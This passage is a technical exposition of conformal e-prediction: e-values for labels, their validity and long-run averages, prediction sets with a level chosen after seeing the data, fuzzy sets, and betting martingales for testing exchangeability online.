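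Conformal e-values depend on the sizes of the scores, so details that have no effect on ranks can matter. Suppose the data are labels without objects, and the score is the estimated odds against a label. One can estimate these odds from the whole bag, which Vovk calls the ordinary version, or leave out the observation being scored, which is the deleted version. If nine labels are A and the tenth is B, the p-value is 1/10 either way. But with half an observation added to each count, a common Bayesian correction for small samples, the ordinary e-value is 8.2 and the deleted one is 9.2. The ordinary e-value is lower because counting the B makes its label look less rare. Vovk (2026), in *Aggregation in conformal e-classification*, found that the deleted version did much better in simulations.

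Both versions are valid, so the choice between scores depends on efficiency, which Vovk measures by the average logarithm of the e-values of the false labels. In an idealised setting with unlimited data, the best score under this criterion is the odds against the label given the object, divided by one less than the number of labels. With ten possible digits, a label with conditional probability 0.01 gets an e-value of (0.99/0.01)/9 = 11, and a label with probability 0.91 gets about 0.01. If the average includes the true label, the best score is 1 divided by the product of the number of labels and the label's conditional probability, which gives e-values of 10 and about 0.11 for the same two labels.

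### The e-value of the true label

We know the last observation's object x but not its label, so a conformal e-predictor tries every possible label, as its p-value counterpart does. For each label y, it computes Sceptic's bet on the bag that holds (x, y) and the earlier observations. The conformal e-value against y is the bet's payoff given that (x, y) came last.

Vovk regards the resulting list of e-values as a soft prediction set, in which each e-value measures how strongly the set excludes a label. Applying a threshold turns it into an ordinary set. One can also predict the label with the smallest e-value. The prediction is confident if every other label has a large e-value and the predicted label does not. If all the e-values are large, the new object is unusual whatever its label.

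To prove validity, suppose the data are exchangeable and y is the true label. Given the bag, each of the n observations has probability 1/n of being the last. The expected e-value given the bag is therefore (α₁ + … + αₙ)/n, which is at most 1. Averaging over bags gives an expectation of at most 1, and exactly 1 if Sceptic always spends the whole capital. The argument does not apply to a false label, because the bag then contains an observation that never occurred. False labels can have e-values far above 1, and a good predictor makes them as large as possible.

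The proof also covers the split version, where we treat the fitted model as fixed and the bag contains only the held-back observations and the new one.

Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Conformal e-prediction in the presence of confounding*, give an example without objects. Suppose that one of 99 earlier patients died, and that a doctor mainly wants to know whether the next patient's death can be ruled out. If the next patient dies, the bag will contain two deaths among 100 patients. Sceptic can spend the whole capital on these two, buying 50 tickets on each at 1/100 per ticket. The e-value against death is therefore 50, and the e-value against survival is 0. Someone who cares equally about both labels can bet half the capital on the deaths and half on the survivals, which lowers the e-value against death to 25 and raises the e-value against survival to about 0.5.

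The proof gives more than an expectation of at most 1. The odds within the bag stay the same for someone who also knows every later observation, so

E(eₙ | the first n observations as an unordered bag, and zₙ₊₁, zₙ₊₂, … in order) ≤ 1.

Vovk calls this the main validity property of conformal e-prediction because it implies the others, though he concedes that it is not very intuitive by itself. In the backward game, it means that Sceptic's bet in each round is fair or unfavourable given everything Reality has revealed so far.

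### E-values that depend on one another

The main property is conditional on the future, but someone who watches the data arrive knows the past. Vovk uses a fair coin to show that this difference matters. Let heads be 1 and tails 0, and use the outcome itself as the score, so that Sceptic spreads the capital evenly over the heads in the bag. If k of the first n tosses landed heads, the next e-value is (n + 1)/(k + 1) for heads and 0 for tails, except that it is 1 if all n + 1 tosses are tails.

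With two tosses, the second e-value is as follows.

| First toss | Second toss | Second e-value |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 |
| heads | tails | 0 |
| tails | heads | 2 |
| tails | tails | 1 |

The expected e-value given the bag is always 1. For instance, a bag with one head and one tail gives an e-value of 0 or 2 with equal probability. But given the first toss, the expected e-value for the second is 0.5 after heads and 1.5 after tails. After k ≥ 1 heads in n tosses, the expected next e-value is (n + 1)/(2(k + 1)), which is 1.25 after three heads in nine tosses and 0.625 after seven.

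The e-values themselves carry this information. If the second e-value differs from 1, the first two tosses were different, and the expectation of the third e-value is then 0.75. If the second e-value equals 1, the tosses were both heads or both tails, and the expectation of the third is 1.25. Successive e-values are therefore dependent, unlike smoothed conformal p-values in the online protocol, and their running product is not in general a test martingale for someone who watches the data arrive.

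### Averages over time

Even so, e-values of the true labels cannot be too large on average for long, at least if they are bounded. Suppose that the data are IID and that no e-value exceeds a constant C. If the game runs backwards from step N, each bet has an expected profit of at most 0 given what Reality has revealed. Vovk applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of such bounded profits can rise above 0, and obtains

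P(the average of e₁, …, e_N is at least 1 + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²N/C²).

For C = 10, N = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, the bound is about 0.03%. The sum of these bounds over all N is finite, so with probability 1 the average reaches 1 + ε at only finitely many values of N. Because this holds for every ε, the average is at most 1 in the long run. If Sceptic always spends the whole capital, the average converges to 1.

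If the raw scores lie between two positive numbers a and b, each normalised e-value is at most b/a, because each score is at most b/a times the average. For example, a classifier whose probabilities never fall below 0.01 can use the reciprocal of the label's probability as the score, which gives C = 100. The bound above then requires a hundred times as many observations as for C = 10.

Vovk also shows that, with probability 1, the excess over 1 is eventually no larger than about √(2(C − 1) ln ln N / N), which is roughly 0.007 for C = 10 and a million observations. For some sequences of bets, the excess approaches this bound infinitely often, so no smaller bound holds for all sequences.

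Without a bound on the e-values, the long-run guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the observations are numbers drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and Sceptic always stakes everything on the largest number in the bag. The e-value at step n is n if the new observation is a record and 0 otherwise. A record has probability 1/n, so each e-value has expectation 1, and in this case the e-values are also independent.

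The average nevertheless exceeds every limit infinitely often. Between step 2ᵏ and step 2ᵏ⁺¹, the number of records has approximately a Poisson distribution with mean ln 2, or about 0.69. Ten records in one stretch are very rare, but there are infinitely many stretches, so this happens infinitely often. Each record contributes at least 2ᵏ, so ten of them raise the average at the end of the stretch to at least 5. The same argument works for any number of records.

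The failure comes entirely from rare, enormous payoffs, so capping the e-values removes it. If they are capped at N^(1/3), the probability that their average reaches 1 + ε is at most exp(−2ε²N^(1/3)). For a million observations the cap is 100, and the bound for ε = 0.2 is again about 0.03%. Little is lost, since an e-value of 100 is already very strong evidence.

### Overlapping groups

All these guarantees are averages over the whole population. The e-values of the true labels might average 1.5 for men and 0.5 for women, which would be unfair to men because the predictor would too often count their true labels as implausible. With p-values, the usual remedy is Mondrian conformal prediction, which partitions the data into categories and compares each observation only with others in its own category. The categories can't overlap, so they can be men and women, but not men, women and Europeans.

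For e-values, it is enough that the scores also average at most 1 within each group. Suppose the bag contains a European man, a non-European man, a European woman and a non-European woman. Sceptic may buy 1.5 tickets on each of the European man and the non-European woman, and 0.5 on each of the other two. The average is then 1 among the men, the women and the Europeans.

The proof of validity is almost unchanged. If someone tells Sceptic that the last person was European, two people remain possible, each with probability 1/2, and the expected payoff is still 1. In general, Vovk conditions on the positions of the group's members, all observations outside the group, and the group's observations as an unordered bag. Every order within the group is then equally probable, so the expected e-value for a new member is the average score in the group. If the data are IID, the e-values are bounded,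 and the scores in the group always average exactly 1, then the average e-value over the steps at which members arrive also converges to 1.

The groups can depend on labels as well as objects. For example, a diagnostic system for Covid could have separate guarantees for people with and without the disease. Membership can also be partial, which makes the group's average a weighted average. Comparable results exist for p-values with groups defined by the objects, but Vovk considers them much harder to obtain.

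A simple way to satisfy the condition is to divide all the raw scores by the largest group average. This is valid, but it can make Sceptic bet too little on the other groups. If the raw averages are 2 for men, 1 for women and 4 for Europeans, dividing by 4 leaves averages of only 0.5 for men and 0.25 for women. Scores that average exactly 1 in every group avoid this, and there are usually many to choose from. With 1,000 observations and three groups, the 1,000 unknown scores have to satisfy only three linear equations.

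The guarantee covers only groups chosen in advance, not their intersections. In the example, the expected e-value for a European man is 1.5, even though the average is 1 for men and 1 for Europeans. To protect European men, one must add them as a fourth group. In a bag this small, the only solution is then to put one ticket on each person, which gives no evidence against anyone.

### The support-vector predictor and its replacement

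Conformal e-prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences that Kolmogorov began in the 1960s. This theory measures how far a sequence departs from randomness by its randomness deficiency, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces the nonconformity score back to that concept. *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness* (Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, 1999) explains that Per Martin-Löf's version of the deficiency corresponds to a universal p-value, while Leonid Levin's is closer to what statisticians now call an e-value. Neither version is computable, so the researchers at Royal Holloway looked for computable approximations.

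They found one in the support vector machine, a learning algorithm that Vladimir Vapnik had helped to invent. It separates two classes with a boundary that has the widest possible margin. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, the observations on the margin or on the wrong side of it. In Vapnik's experiments, these made up 3% to 5% of the data. Gammerman described a confidence rule based on them in a 1997 lecture, now available as *Machine Learning* (2025).

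Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik gave the theory behind the rule in their 1998 conference paper, *Learning by Transduction*. Their score is 1 for a support vector and 0 for any other observation, so Sceptic spreads the capital evenly over the support vectors. If the new observation is one of 40 support vectors among 800 observations, the e-value is 20. Gammerman and his coauthors called e-variables "measures of impossibility" and explained them as lottery tickets. A prediction that excludes a label with an e-value of 20 is right unless something has happened that is as unlikely as winning £20 on a £1 ticket in a fair lottery.

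The new observation must be a support vector under at least one of its two possible labels. Otherwise, removing it would leave the boundary unchanged under both labels, so it would have to lie well clear of the same boundary on both sides at once, which is impossible. At least one label therefore always has a positive e-value, which is large if there are few support vectors.

The method's own predictions were less successful than its confidence measure. Gammerman and colleagues trained it to tell handwritten 2s from 7s and tested it on 100 digits. It made five errors, while an ordinary support vector machine made one. The problem was with digits that were support vectors under both labels. For these, the rule chose the label with the smaller e-value, which is the label that produces more support vectors. But a wrong label typically makes the classes harder to separate and so produces more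 support vectors than the right one.

They therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and used the e-values only to measure confidence. In the results that Vovk and colleagues reproduced in 1999, 93 of 100 test digits were support vectors under only one label, and the machine classified all 93 correctly. The other seven were support vectors under both labels and included the machine's only error.

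In *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999) replaced the e-value with a p-value. They ranked the observations by the weight the support vector machine gives to each one and predicted the label with the larger p-value. In 20,000 trials with 2s and 7s, this method made 640 errors with 20 training examples, compared with 522 for the ordinary support vector machine. With 200 training examples, it made 186 errors and the ordinary machine made 191.

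Poor accuracy in 1998 was thus one motive for the change. It resulted from the rule for choosing a label and from a score that treats all support vectors alike, not from e-values themselves. The simple error guarantee for prediction sets, which appeared explicitly in 2001, and the 2002 independence theorem probably mattered more in the long run. E-prediction then disappeared from the literature for almost two decades.

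Conformal e-prediction returned as statisticians became interested in e-values in general. Vovk posted the first version of *Conformal e-prediction* in January 2020. The revival was slow at first, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer left the subject out of the 2022 edition of *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, their book on conformal prediction. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) showed that every valid prediction set with degrees of exclusion corresponds to an e-value against exchangeability, so finding the best such set amounts to finding the best bet against exchangeability.

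Vovk and Wang have since extended the method to the effects of interventions. If doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, the outcomes of treated patients are a poor guide to how the drug would affect a typical patient. When the records include severity, Vovk and Wang combine an e-predictor for severity with one for the outcome given treatment and severity. This gives a valid e-value against each possible outcome of giving the drug to a patient regardless of severity. The e-value remains valid when doctors change how they choose treatments in response to earlier patients' treatments and severity, but the proof does not cover doctors who also react to earlier outcomes.

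## Prediction sets built from e-values

A conformal e-predictor gives each possible label an e-value, but many users want a set of labels with a stated error rate. The simplest way to get one is to keep every label whose e-value is below 1/ε. The set misses the true label only if that label's e-value is 1/ε or more, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most ε. The coverage is therefore at least 1 − ε, as with conformal p-values. For ε = 0.05, the set excludes labels with e-values of 20 or more.

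### Set sizes at a fixed level

Suppose we normalise the scores as before, dividing each by the average score in the bag. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that, if the n earlier scores add up to S, the set excludes a label when its score is at least S/((n + 1)ε − 1). If (n + 1)ε is 1 or less, the set excludes nothing.

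With 19 earlier scores averaging 1, a new score of 10 gets an e-value of 20 × 10/29, or about 6.9, so the label stays in the 95% set. If 10 is larger than all the earlier scores, the label's p-value is 0.05 and the p-value set excludes it. With 99 earlier scores averaging 1, the new score must reach 99/4, or about 25, before the e-value set excludes the label. The p-value set excludes it once the score exceeds the fifth largest of the 99. If the scores are absolute residuals from a normal distribution, the fifth largest is typically about 2.5, so the e-value interval is about ten times as wide. More data hardly help, because if the earlier scores still average 1, the score needed for the e-value set to exclude a label never falls below 20.

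Vovk proves that an e-value set always contains the p-value set built from the same scores. With 99 earlier observations, if a label is in the 95% p-value set, at least six of the 100 scores are at least as large as the new one. The normalised scores add up to 100, so the new one is at most 100/6, or about 16.7. This is below the threshold of 1/ε = 20, so the label is in the e-value set too. Vovk also shows that the e-value set is usually strictly larger, unless nearly all the normalised scores are close to 0 or to 1/ε, which makes the bet almost all-or-nothing.

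The score determines how much wider the e-value interval is than the p-value interval. Squaring the absolute residuals leaves their ranks and p-values unchanged but changes the e-values. For normal residuals with standard deviation σ and a very large held-back sample, the 95% e-value interval extends 16σ on each side if the score is the absolute residual, 4.5σ if it is the square, and 2.6σ if it is the sixth power. The p-value interval extends 1.96σ in every case. High powers put most of Sceptic's money on the largest residuals, which brings the bet closer to all-or-nothing. The best power depends on the distribution of the residuals, and a few extreme residuals can make a high power a poor choice.

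Randomisation can also shrink the set. In *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, Nick Koning and Sam van Meer draw a uniform random number U and exclude a label if its e-value is at least U/ε. This keeps the coverage at 1 − ε and would exclude the label with an e-value of 6.9 about 34% of the time. They advise against randomising unless the user really needs a yes-or-no answer for each label.

### Choosing ε after seeing the data

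In a medical example from Gauthier and colleagues, a 99% prediction set contains seven diagnoses, too many to act on, while the 98% set contains three. Most doctors would prefer the smaller set. But the usual coverage guarantee assumes that the doctor fixed ε before seeing the data, and choosing it afterwards is a form of p-hacking.

E-value sets have a guarantee that allows this choice. Let ε̃ be the chosen level, which may depend on the data in any way, and let C(ε̃) be the set of labels with e-values below 1/ε̃. If Y is the true label, then

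E[ P(Y is not in C(ε̃) | ε̃) / ε̃ ] ≤ 1.

The fraction compares the actual error probability at the chosen level with the level itself. The inequality holds because the e-value of Y is at least 1/ε̃ whenever the set excludes Y. A variable that equals 1/ε̃ when the set excludes Y and 0 otherwise therefore never exceeds this e-value, whose expectation is at most 1. In terms of fines, if the doctor pays 50 for a wrong 98% set and 100 for a wrong 99% set, the expected fine is at most 1, however the doctor chooses between them.

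The guarantee holds on average over the chosen levels, but it need not hold at each one. Suppose a doctor chooses 2% half of the time and never errs in those cases, and chooses 10% the other half and errs in 20% of them. The ratios of error rate to chosen level are 0 and 2, which average to 1, so the guarantee holds. But the overall error rate is 10%, while the average chosen level is 6%.

P-value sets have no such guarantee. The lowest level at which a p-value set excludes the true label is that label's p-value, so in the worst case the average ratio is the expectation of 1/p. This is about 3.6 with 20 observations, no ties and no smoothing, and infinite for smoothed p-values. An ordinary 95% set can be treated as an e-value set by giving each excluded label an e-value of 20 and every other label 0. The set then stays the same for any ε̃ above 5% but includes every label for any ε̃ below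 5%. Koning and van Meer also prove a converse. If a family of sets defined by thresholds 1/ε̃ satisfies the guarantee for every rule for choosing ε̃, the numbers compared with those thresholds must be valid e-values.

### Limiting the size of the set

The most direct use of a flexible level is to fix the size of the set and let ε̃ adjust. This is one of three applications in Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose that four diagnoses have e-values of 0.2, 3, 12 and 40. A doctor who wants at most two diagnoses must exclude those with e-values of 12 and 40, so ε̃ is 1/12, or 8.3%. Allowing three lowers ε̃ to 2.5%, and allowing only one raises it to 33%.

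In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) let the size limit depend on the data, so that a rare condition can have a longer list than a common one. Their formula for the coverage, 1 − E[ε̃], is an approximation that requires ε̃ to vary little, as the example of the doctor with a 10% error rate shows. To estimate E[ε̃], they treat each held-back observation in turn as the new one, find the level the size limit would require, and average these levels. For IID data with bounded scores and some further conditions, the error of this estimate shrinks like 1/√n. If the estimated coverage is too low, the user can reject the set.

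*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* tests limits on set size using chest X-rays, allowing at most five candidate combinations of symptoms and at most two candidates for the number of symptoms. The sets contained 3.57 combinations and 1.80 numbers on average. Their coverage was 89% and 91%, well above the approximate targets of 77% and 82%. *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) also chooses ε̃ as the lowest level that keeps a measure of the set within a limit.

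A strict limit can force a very high ε̃ on a difficult case. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies*, Gauthier and colleagues instead train a neural network to choose the level for each new object. The network minimises the size of the set plus λε̃, where a larger λ favours coverage. They train it on the held-back observations, again treating each in turn as the new one. The guarantee allows ε̃ to depend on all the data, so they can use the same observations to train the network and compute the e-values.

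The second application in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* is to data that arrive in batches, with a prediction to make in each. Multiplying the e-values of the true labels from successive batches gives a test martingale if each batch is exchangeable given the earlier ones. The prediction set for each new batch contains the labels that would keep this product below 1/ε. By Ville's inequality, the probability that at least one set misses its true label is at most ε. Gauthier and colleagues tried this on 50 batches of images of handwritten characters, with 62 possible letters and digits. Coverage exceeded the target, and most sets were fairly small. Some contained all 62 characters, which happens when the product is so low that no label could raise it to 1/ε.

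### Averaging over splits of the data

Split conformal prediction holds back some observations from training. To reduce this waste, cross-conformal prediction divides the data into K folds. It holds back each fold in turn, trains a model on the others, and averages the K resulting p-values or e-values for each label.

Validity follows for e-values because their average is always an e-value, whereas an average of p-values need not be a p-value. Let p₁ be uniform on [0,1], and let p₂ equal 0.1 − p₁ if p₁ is at most 0.1 and p₁ otherwise. Then p₂ is also uniform, but the average of the two is 0.05 with probability 10%. This is the worst case because twice the average is always a p-value.

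Cross-conformal prediction sets built from p-values have a proved coverage of only about 1 − 2ε. For five folds, 1,000 observations and ε = 0.05, the bound in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* is 89.2%. In practice the coverage is usually close to 95%, though Vovk notes that excessive randomisation can make it fall short of that level.

The same factor of 2 appears in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024), which combines several 95% sets by keeping the labels that most of them contain. The merged set is guaranteed to have 90% coverage. A short proof gives each label an e-value of 20 from every set that excludes it and 0 from every set that contains it. If at least half of the sets exclude a label, its average e-value is at least 10, and the true label has an average that high with probability at most 10%.

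Averaging also helps when human annotators disagree about the right label, the third application of Gauthier and colleagues. One method is to repeatedly draw one annotator's label for each held-back image, compute a p-value each time and average the p-values. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) proves that this method has coverage of at least 1 − 2ε and observes coverage of about 1 − ε. Replacing the p-values with e-values raises the guarantee to 1 − ε.

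At a fixed level, the factor of 2 is a weak reason to prefer e-values. In the example with 1,000 observations, the p-value method has a proved coverage of 95% when run at ε = 0.021. For normal residuals, this widens the intervals by about 18%, while even the sixth-power e-value widens them by 32%.

Vovk (2026) used simulations to study how best to average e-values. Each simulation had 12,000 observations, each consisting of a label without an object. He again measured efficiency by the average logarithm of the false labels' e-values, over 10,000 runs. Three folds worked best with 10 possible labels, and ten folds with 100 labels. With two labels, it was better to train on one fold and hold back the others, and 20 folds worked best, which means training on 600 observations and holding back 11,400. More labels require more training data, so the usual advice to use five or ten folds doesn't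 apply here. For p-values, efficiency kept improving as the number of folds grew.

Vovk also averaged over repeated random splits, which allows any proportion of training data. Results improved from one split to ten, and again from ten to a hundred. If no good proportion is known, one can choose a proportion at random for each split, though this loses some efficiency when there are 10 or 100 labels.

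Part of the measured gain may be an artefact, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. For e-values of 1 and 100, the logarithm of the average is 3.9 and the average of the logarithms is 2.3. Vovk leaves open whether the improvement is real in any other sense, and his criterion does not measure whether averaging makes sets smaller at a fixed ε. Averaging clearly makes the results more stable, however. For 1,000 random splits of one data set, he computed the e-value of a label with a probability of about 1 in 12,600. The e-values fell into two separate clusters, one below 800 and one above, so the result from a single split would have depended heavily on chance.

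### Fuzzy prediction sets

Koning and van Meer propose reporting the e-values themselves, much like Vovk's soft prediction sets. In their fuzzy prediction set, an e-value of e means that the set excludes the label at level 1/e. An ordinary 95% set gives every label an e-value of 0 or 20. Averaging two such sets gives a label 20 if both exclude it, 10 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. Converting the average back into an ordinary 95% set would turn the 10s into 0s.

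The best fuzzy set depends on how much one values different amounts of evidence. Koning and van Meer describe this with a utility function U and maximise the expected total utility of the e-values over all possible labels. They compute the expectation using an estimate of the data's distribution. If the estimate is poor, the set is still valid but may be less informative.

If U(e) = log e, the best score is the reciprocal of the label's estimated probability, divided by the average of these reciprocals over the bag. This agrees with Vovk's result for the average that includes the true label. With the power utility (eʰ − 1)/h, where h < 1, the best score raises the reciprocals to the power 1/(1 − h) before normalising, so h = 1/2 squares them. As h approaches 1, the bet concentrates more on the least probable observations.

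Ordinary conformal prediction corresponds to a utility that grows in proportion to the e-value up to 1/ε and then stays constant. Apart from ties, the best bet under this utility gives an e-value of 1/ε to the least probable observations in the bag and 0 to the rest. Ordinary conformal sets therefore have the smallest expected size among valid sets when the nonconformity score ranks observations from most to least probable. This holds for every distribution that gives the same ranking.

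These utilities were compared on the same collection of handwritten characters that Gauthier and colleagues used. For an image of the letter d, with all e-values capped at 1,000, two of the fuzzy sets correspond approximately to the following ordinary sets.

| Chosen level ε̃ | Power utility with h = 1/2 | All-or-nothing utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or more | d | d, 0, G, b |
| 0.00125 to 0.01 | d, 0, G, b | d, 0, G, b |
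| 0.001 to 0.00125 | d, 0, G, b, J, a | d, 0, G, b |
| below 0.001 | all 62 characters | all 62 characters |

The power utility identifies the letter at the 1% level, which the all-or-nothing utility cannot do at any level, but it needs a slightly higher level than the all-or-nothing utility does to narrow the choice to four characters. Logarithmic utility without the cap gives very strong evidence against characters such as 9 and R, but it leaves at least 13 characters in the set at every level below 10%. Koning and van Meer conclude that the logarithm, the standard choice in research on e-values, may be better suited to ruling out diseases in a preliminary diagnosis than to tasks that require a single answer. It is still an open question which utility to use for which decision.

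Fuzzy sets can also guide decisions directly. For a given decision, let B be the largest value, over all possible labels, of the loss under that label divided by the label's e-value. The actual loss divided by B is at most the e-value of the true label, so the expectation of this ratio is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the loss therefore exceeds 10B with probability at most 10%. Suppose a treatment would cause a loss of 100 under a disease with an e-value of 50, and a loss of 5 under the only other possible disease, with an e-value of 1. Then B is 5, because the strong evidence against the first disease reduces its contribution to 2.

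### The price of leaving the level open

P-values are the better choice for someone who will only ever want 95% sets, because they give smaller sets from the same scores. Gauthier and colleagues accept larger sets in return for the freedom to choose ε later. How much larger the sets are depends on how much of that freedom one needs, because a suitable decreasing function turns any p-value into an e-value.

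Suppose the doctor knows in advance that the choice will be between a 99% set and a 98% set. A label can then get an e-value of 100 if its p-value is at most 0.005, 50 if its p-value is between 0.005 and 0.015, and 0 otherwise. This function has integral 100 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.01 = 1, so it gives valid e-values. The 99% set excludes labels with p-values up to 0.005, and the 98% set excludes those up to 0.015, compared with the usual thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02.

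Keeping every confidence level available can require much more data. With the function f(p) = 1/(2√p), a 99% set excludes a label only if its p-value is at most 0.000025. An unsmoothed conformal p-value cannot be that small with fewer than 40,000 observations.

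## Testing exchangeability online by betting on conformal p-values

Conformal prediction sets keep their coverage only while the data are exchangeable. If the true label becomes known after each prediction, one can test this assumption as the data arrive. For exchangeable data, the smoothed conformal p-values of the true labels are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Sceptic bets against this, and a large capital is evidence against exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* traces the test to a 2003 paper by Vovk and two colleagues, published a year after Vovk proved that the p-values are independent.

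### The algorithm and its validity

A betting function is a nonnegative function on [0,1] with integral 1. Sceptic starts with a capital of S₀ = 1, and step n goes as follows:

1. Sceptic chooses a betting function fₙ, which may depend on the earlier p-values p₁, …, pₙ₋₁.
2. Observation zₙ arrives with its true label, and the algorithm scores all n observations afresh.
3. The algorithm computes the smoothed p-value pₙ from the scores and a new random number θₙ.
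4. Sceptic's capital becomes Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ × fₙ(pₙ).

The resulting sequence of capitals is a conformal test martingale. Suppose Sceptic's betting function equals 1.5 for p-values up to 1/2 and 0.5 above that. If 30 of the first 1,000 observations have higher scores than the 1,000th, and none of the others ties with it, the p-value lies between 0.030 and 0.031, and the capital grows by half. At the first step there is nothing to compare the observation with, so Sceptic bets on a random number, p₁ = θ₁.

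If the data are exchangeable, S is a test martingale. Conditioning on p₁, …, pₙ₋₁ fixes Sₙ₋₁ and the function fₙ, while pₙ remains uniform on [0,1] because it is independent of the earlier p-values. The conditional expected value of Sₙ is therefore Sₙ₋₁ times the integral of fₙ, which equals Sₙ₋₁ because fₙ integrates to 1. The capital also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, as the definition of a test martingale requires.

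By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound holds for every exchangeable distribution, every nonconformity score and every way of choosing the betting functions, so the choice of score and betting functions affects only efficiency. The proof uses the filtration generated by the p-values rather than the observations, because no useful martingale exists under exchangeability in the filtration of the raw data.

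Because the bets depend on the data only through the p-values, the capital has the same distribution whichever exchangeable distribution generates the data. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses this to simulate the capital under exchangeability, feeding the betting rule uniform random numbers in place of p-values.

### Power bets and the postal digits

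If new observations start to look strange among the old ones, their p-values will be small. The first betting functions therefore rewarded small p-values. They have the form

f(u) = κu^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1,

and are the same functions that turn a single p-value into an e-value. For κ = 0.5, the capital is multiplied by 5 at p = 0.01 and by 0.5 at p = 1, and it stays the same at p = 0.25. A smaller κ gives a bolder bet. For κ = 0.1, the factors at p = 0.01 and p = 1 are about 6.3 and 0.1.

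Sceptic does not know the best κ in advance, but can spread the starting capital over all values of κ and let each share grow or shrink separately. The total capital, called the simple mixture, is the average of the capitals for the different κ. It is a test martingale because an average of test martingales is also a test martingale.

The standard demonstration uses 9,298 images of handwritten digits from US postal codes, originally ordered with 7,291 training images followed by 2,007 test images. Vovk (2021) scores the images in *Testing Randomness Online* with the same ratio of nearest-neighbour distances as before. The simple mixture turns an initial capital of 1 into 2.18 × 10¹⁰. A more elaborate strategy, which moves capital between values of κ over time and does not bet on some steps, reaches 4.71 × 10¹⁸. In Vovk's view, the evidence after about 2,400 digits would already have been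 a good reason to retrain a digit classifier.

When the same strategy bet on a random shuffle of the digits, it finished with a capital of 0.0142. Shuffling makes any data set exchangeable, so this confirms that the earlier gain came from the order of the digits. The loss after shuffling is typical, since a strategy that keeps betting against the uniformity of p-values loses capital exponentially when they are in fact uniform. This makes later changes harder to detect unless one uses a procedure that can restart, such as CUSUM.

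### The best betting function

Suppose that the p-values are independent with density ρ. The betting function f that maximizes the expected growth of the logarithm of the capital is then ρ itself. This is a continuous version of Kelly betting on a horse race. The logarithm is the natural scale because it turns the capital, a product of the factors f(pₙ), into a sum. By the law of large numbers, this sum grows by an average of ∫ρ log f per step in the long run.

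To see that no other betting function beats ρ, compare the two growth rates. The difference between the rate for f and the rate for ρ is ∫ρ log(f/ρ). Since log x ≤ x − 1, this is at most ∫(f − ρ) = 1 − 1 = 0. The best rate is therefore

∫ρ log ρ,

the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from the uniform distribution. It is zero if the p-values are uniform and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose three quarters of the p-values fall below 1/2, and the p-values are spread evenly within each half of [0, 1]. Their density is then 1.5 on the lower half and 0.5 on the upper half. If we use this density as the betting function, the log of the capital grows on average by 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5, or about 0.13, per step, so the capital typically grows a hundredfold in about 35 steps. A betting function equal to 1.9 on the lower half and 0.1 on the upper half increases the expected capital faster,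 by 45% per step instead of 25%. But its average log growth is about −0.09, so the capital typically shrinks by about 9% per step. The expected capital is high only because of rare sequences in which unusually many p-values fall below 1/2.

Vovk (2021), in *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, works out such bets for a change in a stream of 10,000 zeros and ones. The probability of a 1 is 0.1 for the first half and 0.4 for the second, and each observation is its own score. Just after the change, about a tenth of the data are 1s, so a new 1 has a p-value below about 0.1. A 1 now occurs with probability 0.4, so the best bet multiplies the capital by 4 after a 1 and by 2/3 after a 0. By the end, a quarter of all observations are 1s, and the factors are only 1.6 and 0.8. The growth rate has fallen from 0.31 to 0.05 per step because the new data have become part of the comparison group.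 The final capital is still about 10²⁵⁶.

This strategy uses the change point and both probabilities, which a real bettor would not know. Vovk also tried a strategy that starts without betting and, at every step, moves 0.1% of its idle capital into 9,801 different bets. Each bet has its own pair of values a and b, and uses a step function equal to b/a for p-values up to a and (1 − b)/(1 − a) for larger ones. This second strategy reached 7.85 × 10¹⁹⁴, about 61 orders of magnitude less than the first strategy's roughly 10²⁵⁶.

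### Bets learned from earlier p-values

Sceptic can also estimate ρ from the p-values seen so far and use the estimate as the next betting function. Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues introduced this plug-in approach in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) because p-values need not become small when exchangeability fails. For example, if the observations are ideal shapes distorted by noise that decreases over time, new observations look less strange than old ones, so their p-values cluster near 1, where power bets lose money.

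Their estimate is a smooth curve fitted to the earlier p-values and to mirror images of them beyond 0 and 1, which they add because such curves are usually poor near the ends of an interval. Suppose the distribution of the p-values converges to one with a positive continuous density, and the logarithm of the estimate converges uniformly to that of the density. Then the long-run growth rate of capital under the plug-in bets is at least as high as under any fixed positive continuous betting function, though the plug-in bets may still end with less capital after a given number of steps.

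This happened with the postal digits, where the plug-in bets reached 3.9 × 10⁸ and the simple mixture 2.0 × 10¹⁰. Power bets suit these p-values, and the plug-in method lost capital while learning their distribution. For 6,435 patches of a satellite image, the density of the p-values has a second peak that power bets cannot match, and the plug-in bets finished with 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and the simple mixture with 560. After the first 1,000 patches, the plug-in bets had 3.74 × 10¹⁵ and the simple mixture 0.013, so someone monitoring the data with power bets would have seen no evidence against exchangeability at that point.

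A histogram is a simpler estimate. Divide [0,1] into B equal bins, and put C imaginary p-values in each to keep the first estimates stable. If nᵢ of the n − 1 earlier p-values are in bin i, the next betting function equals

(C + nᵢ) / (C + (n − 1)/B)

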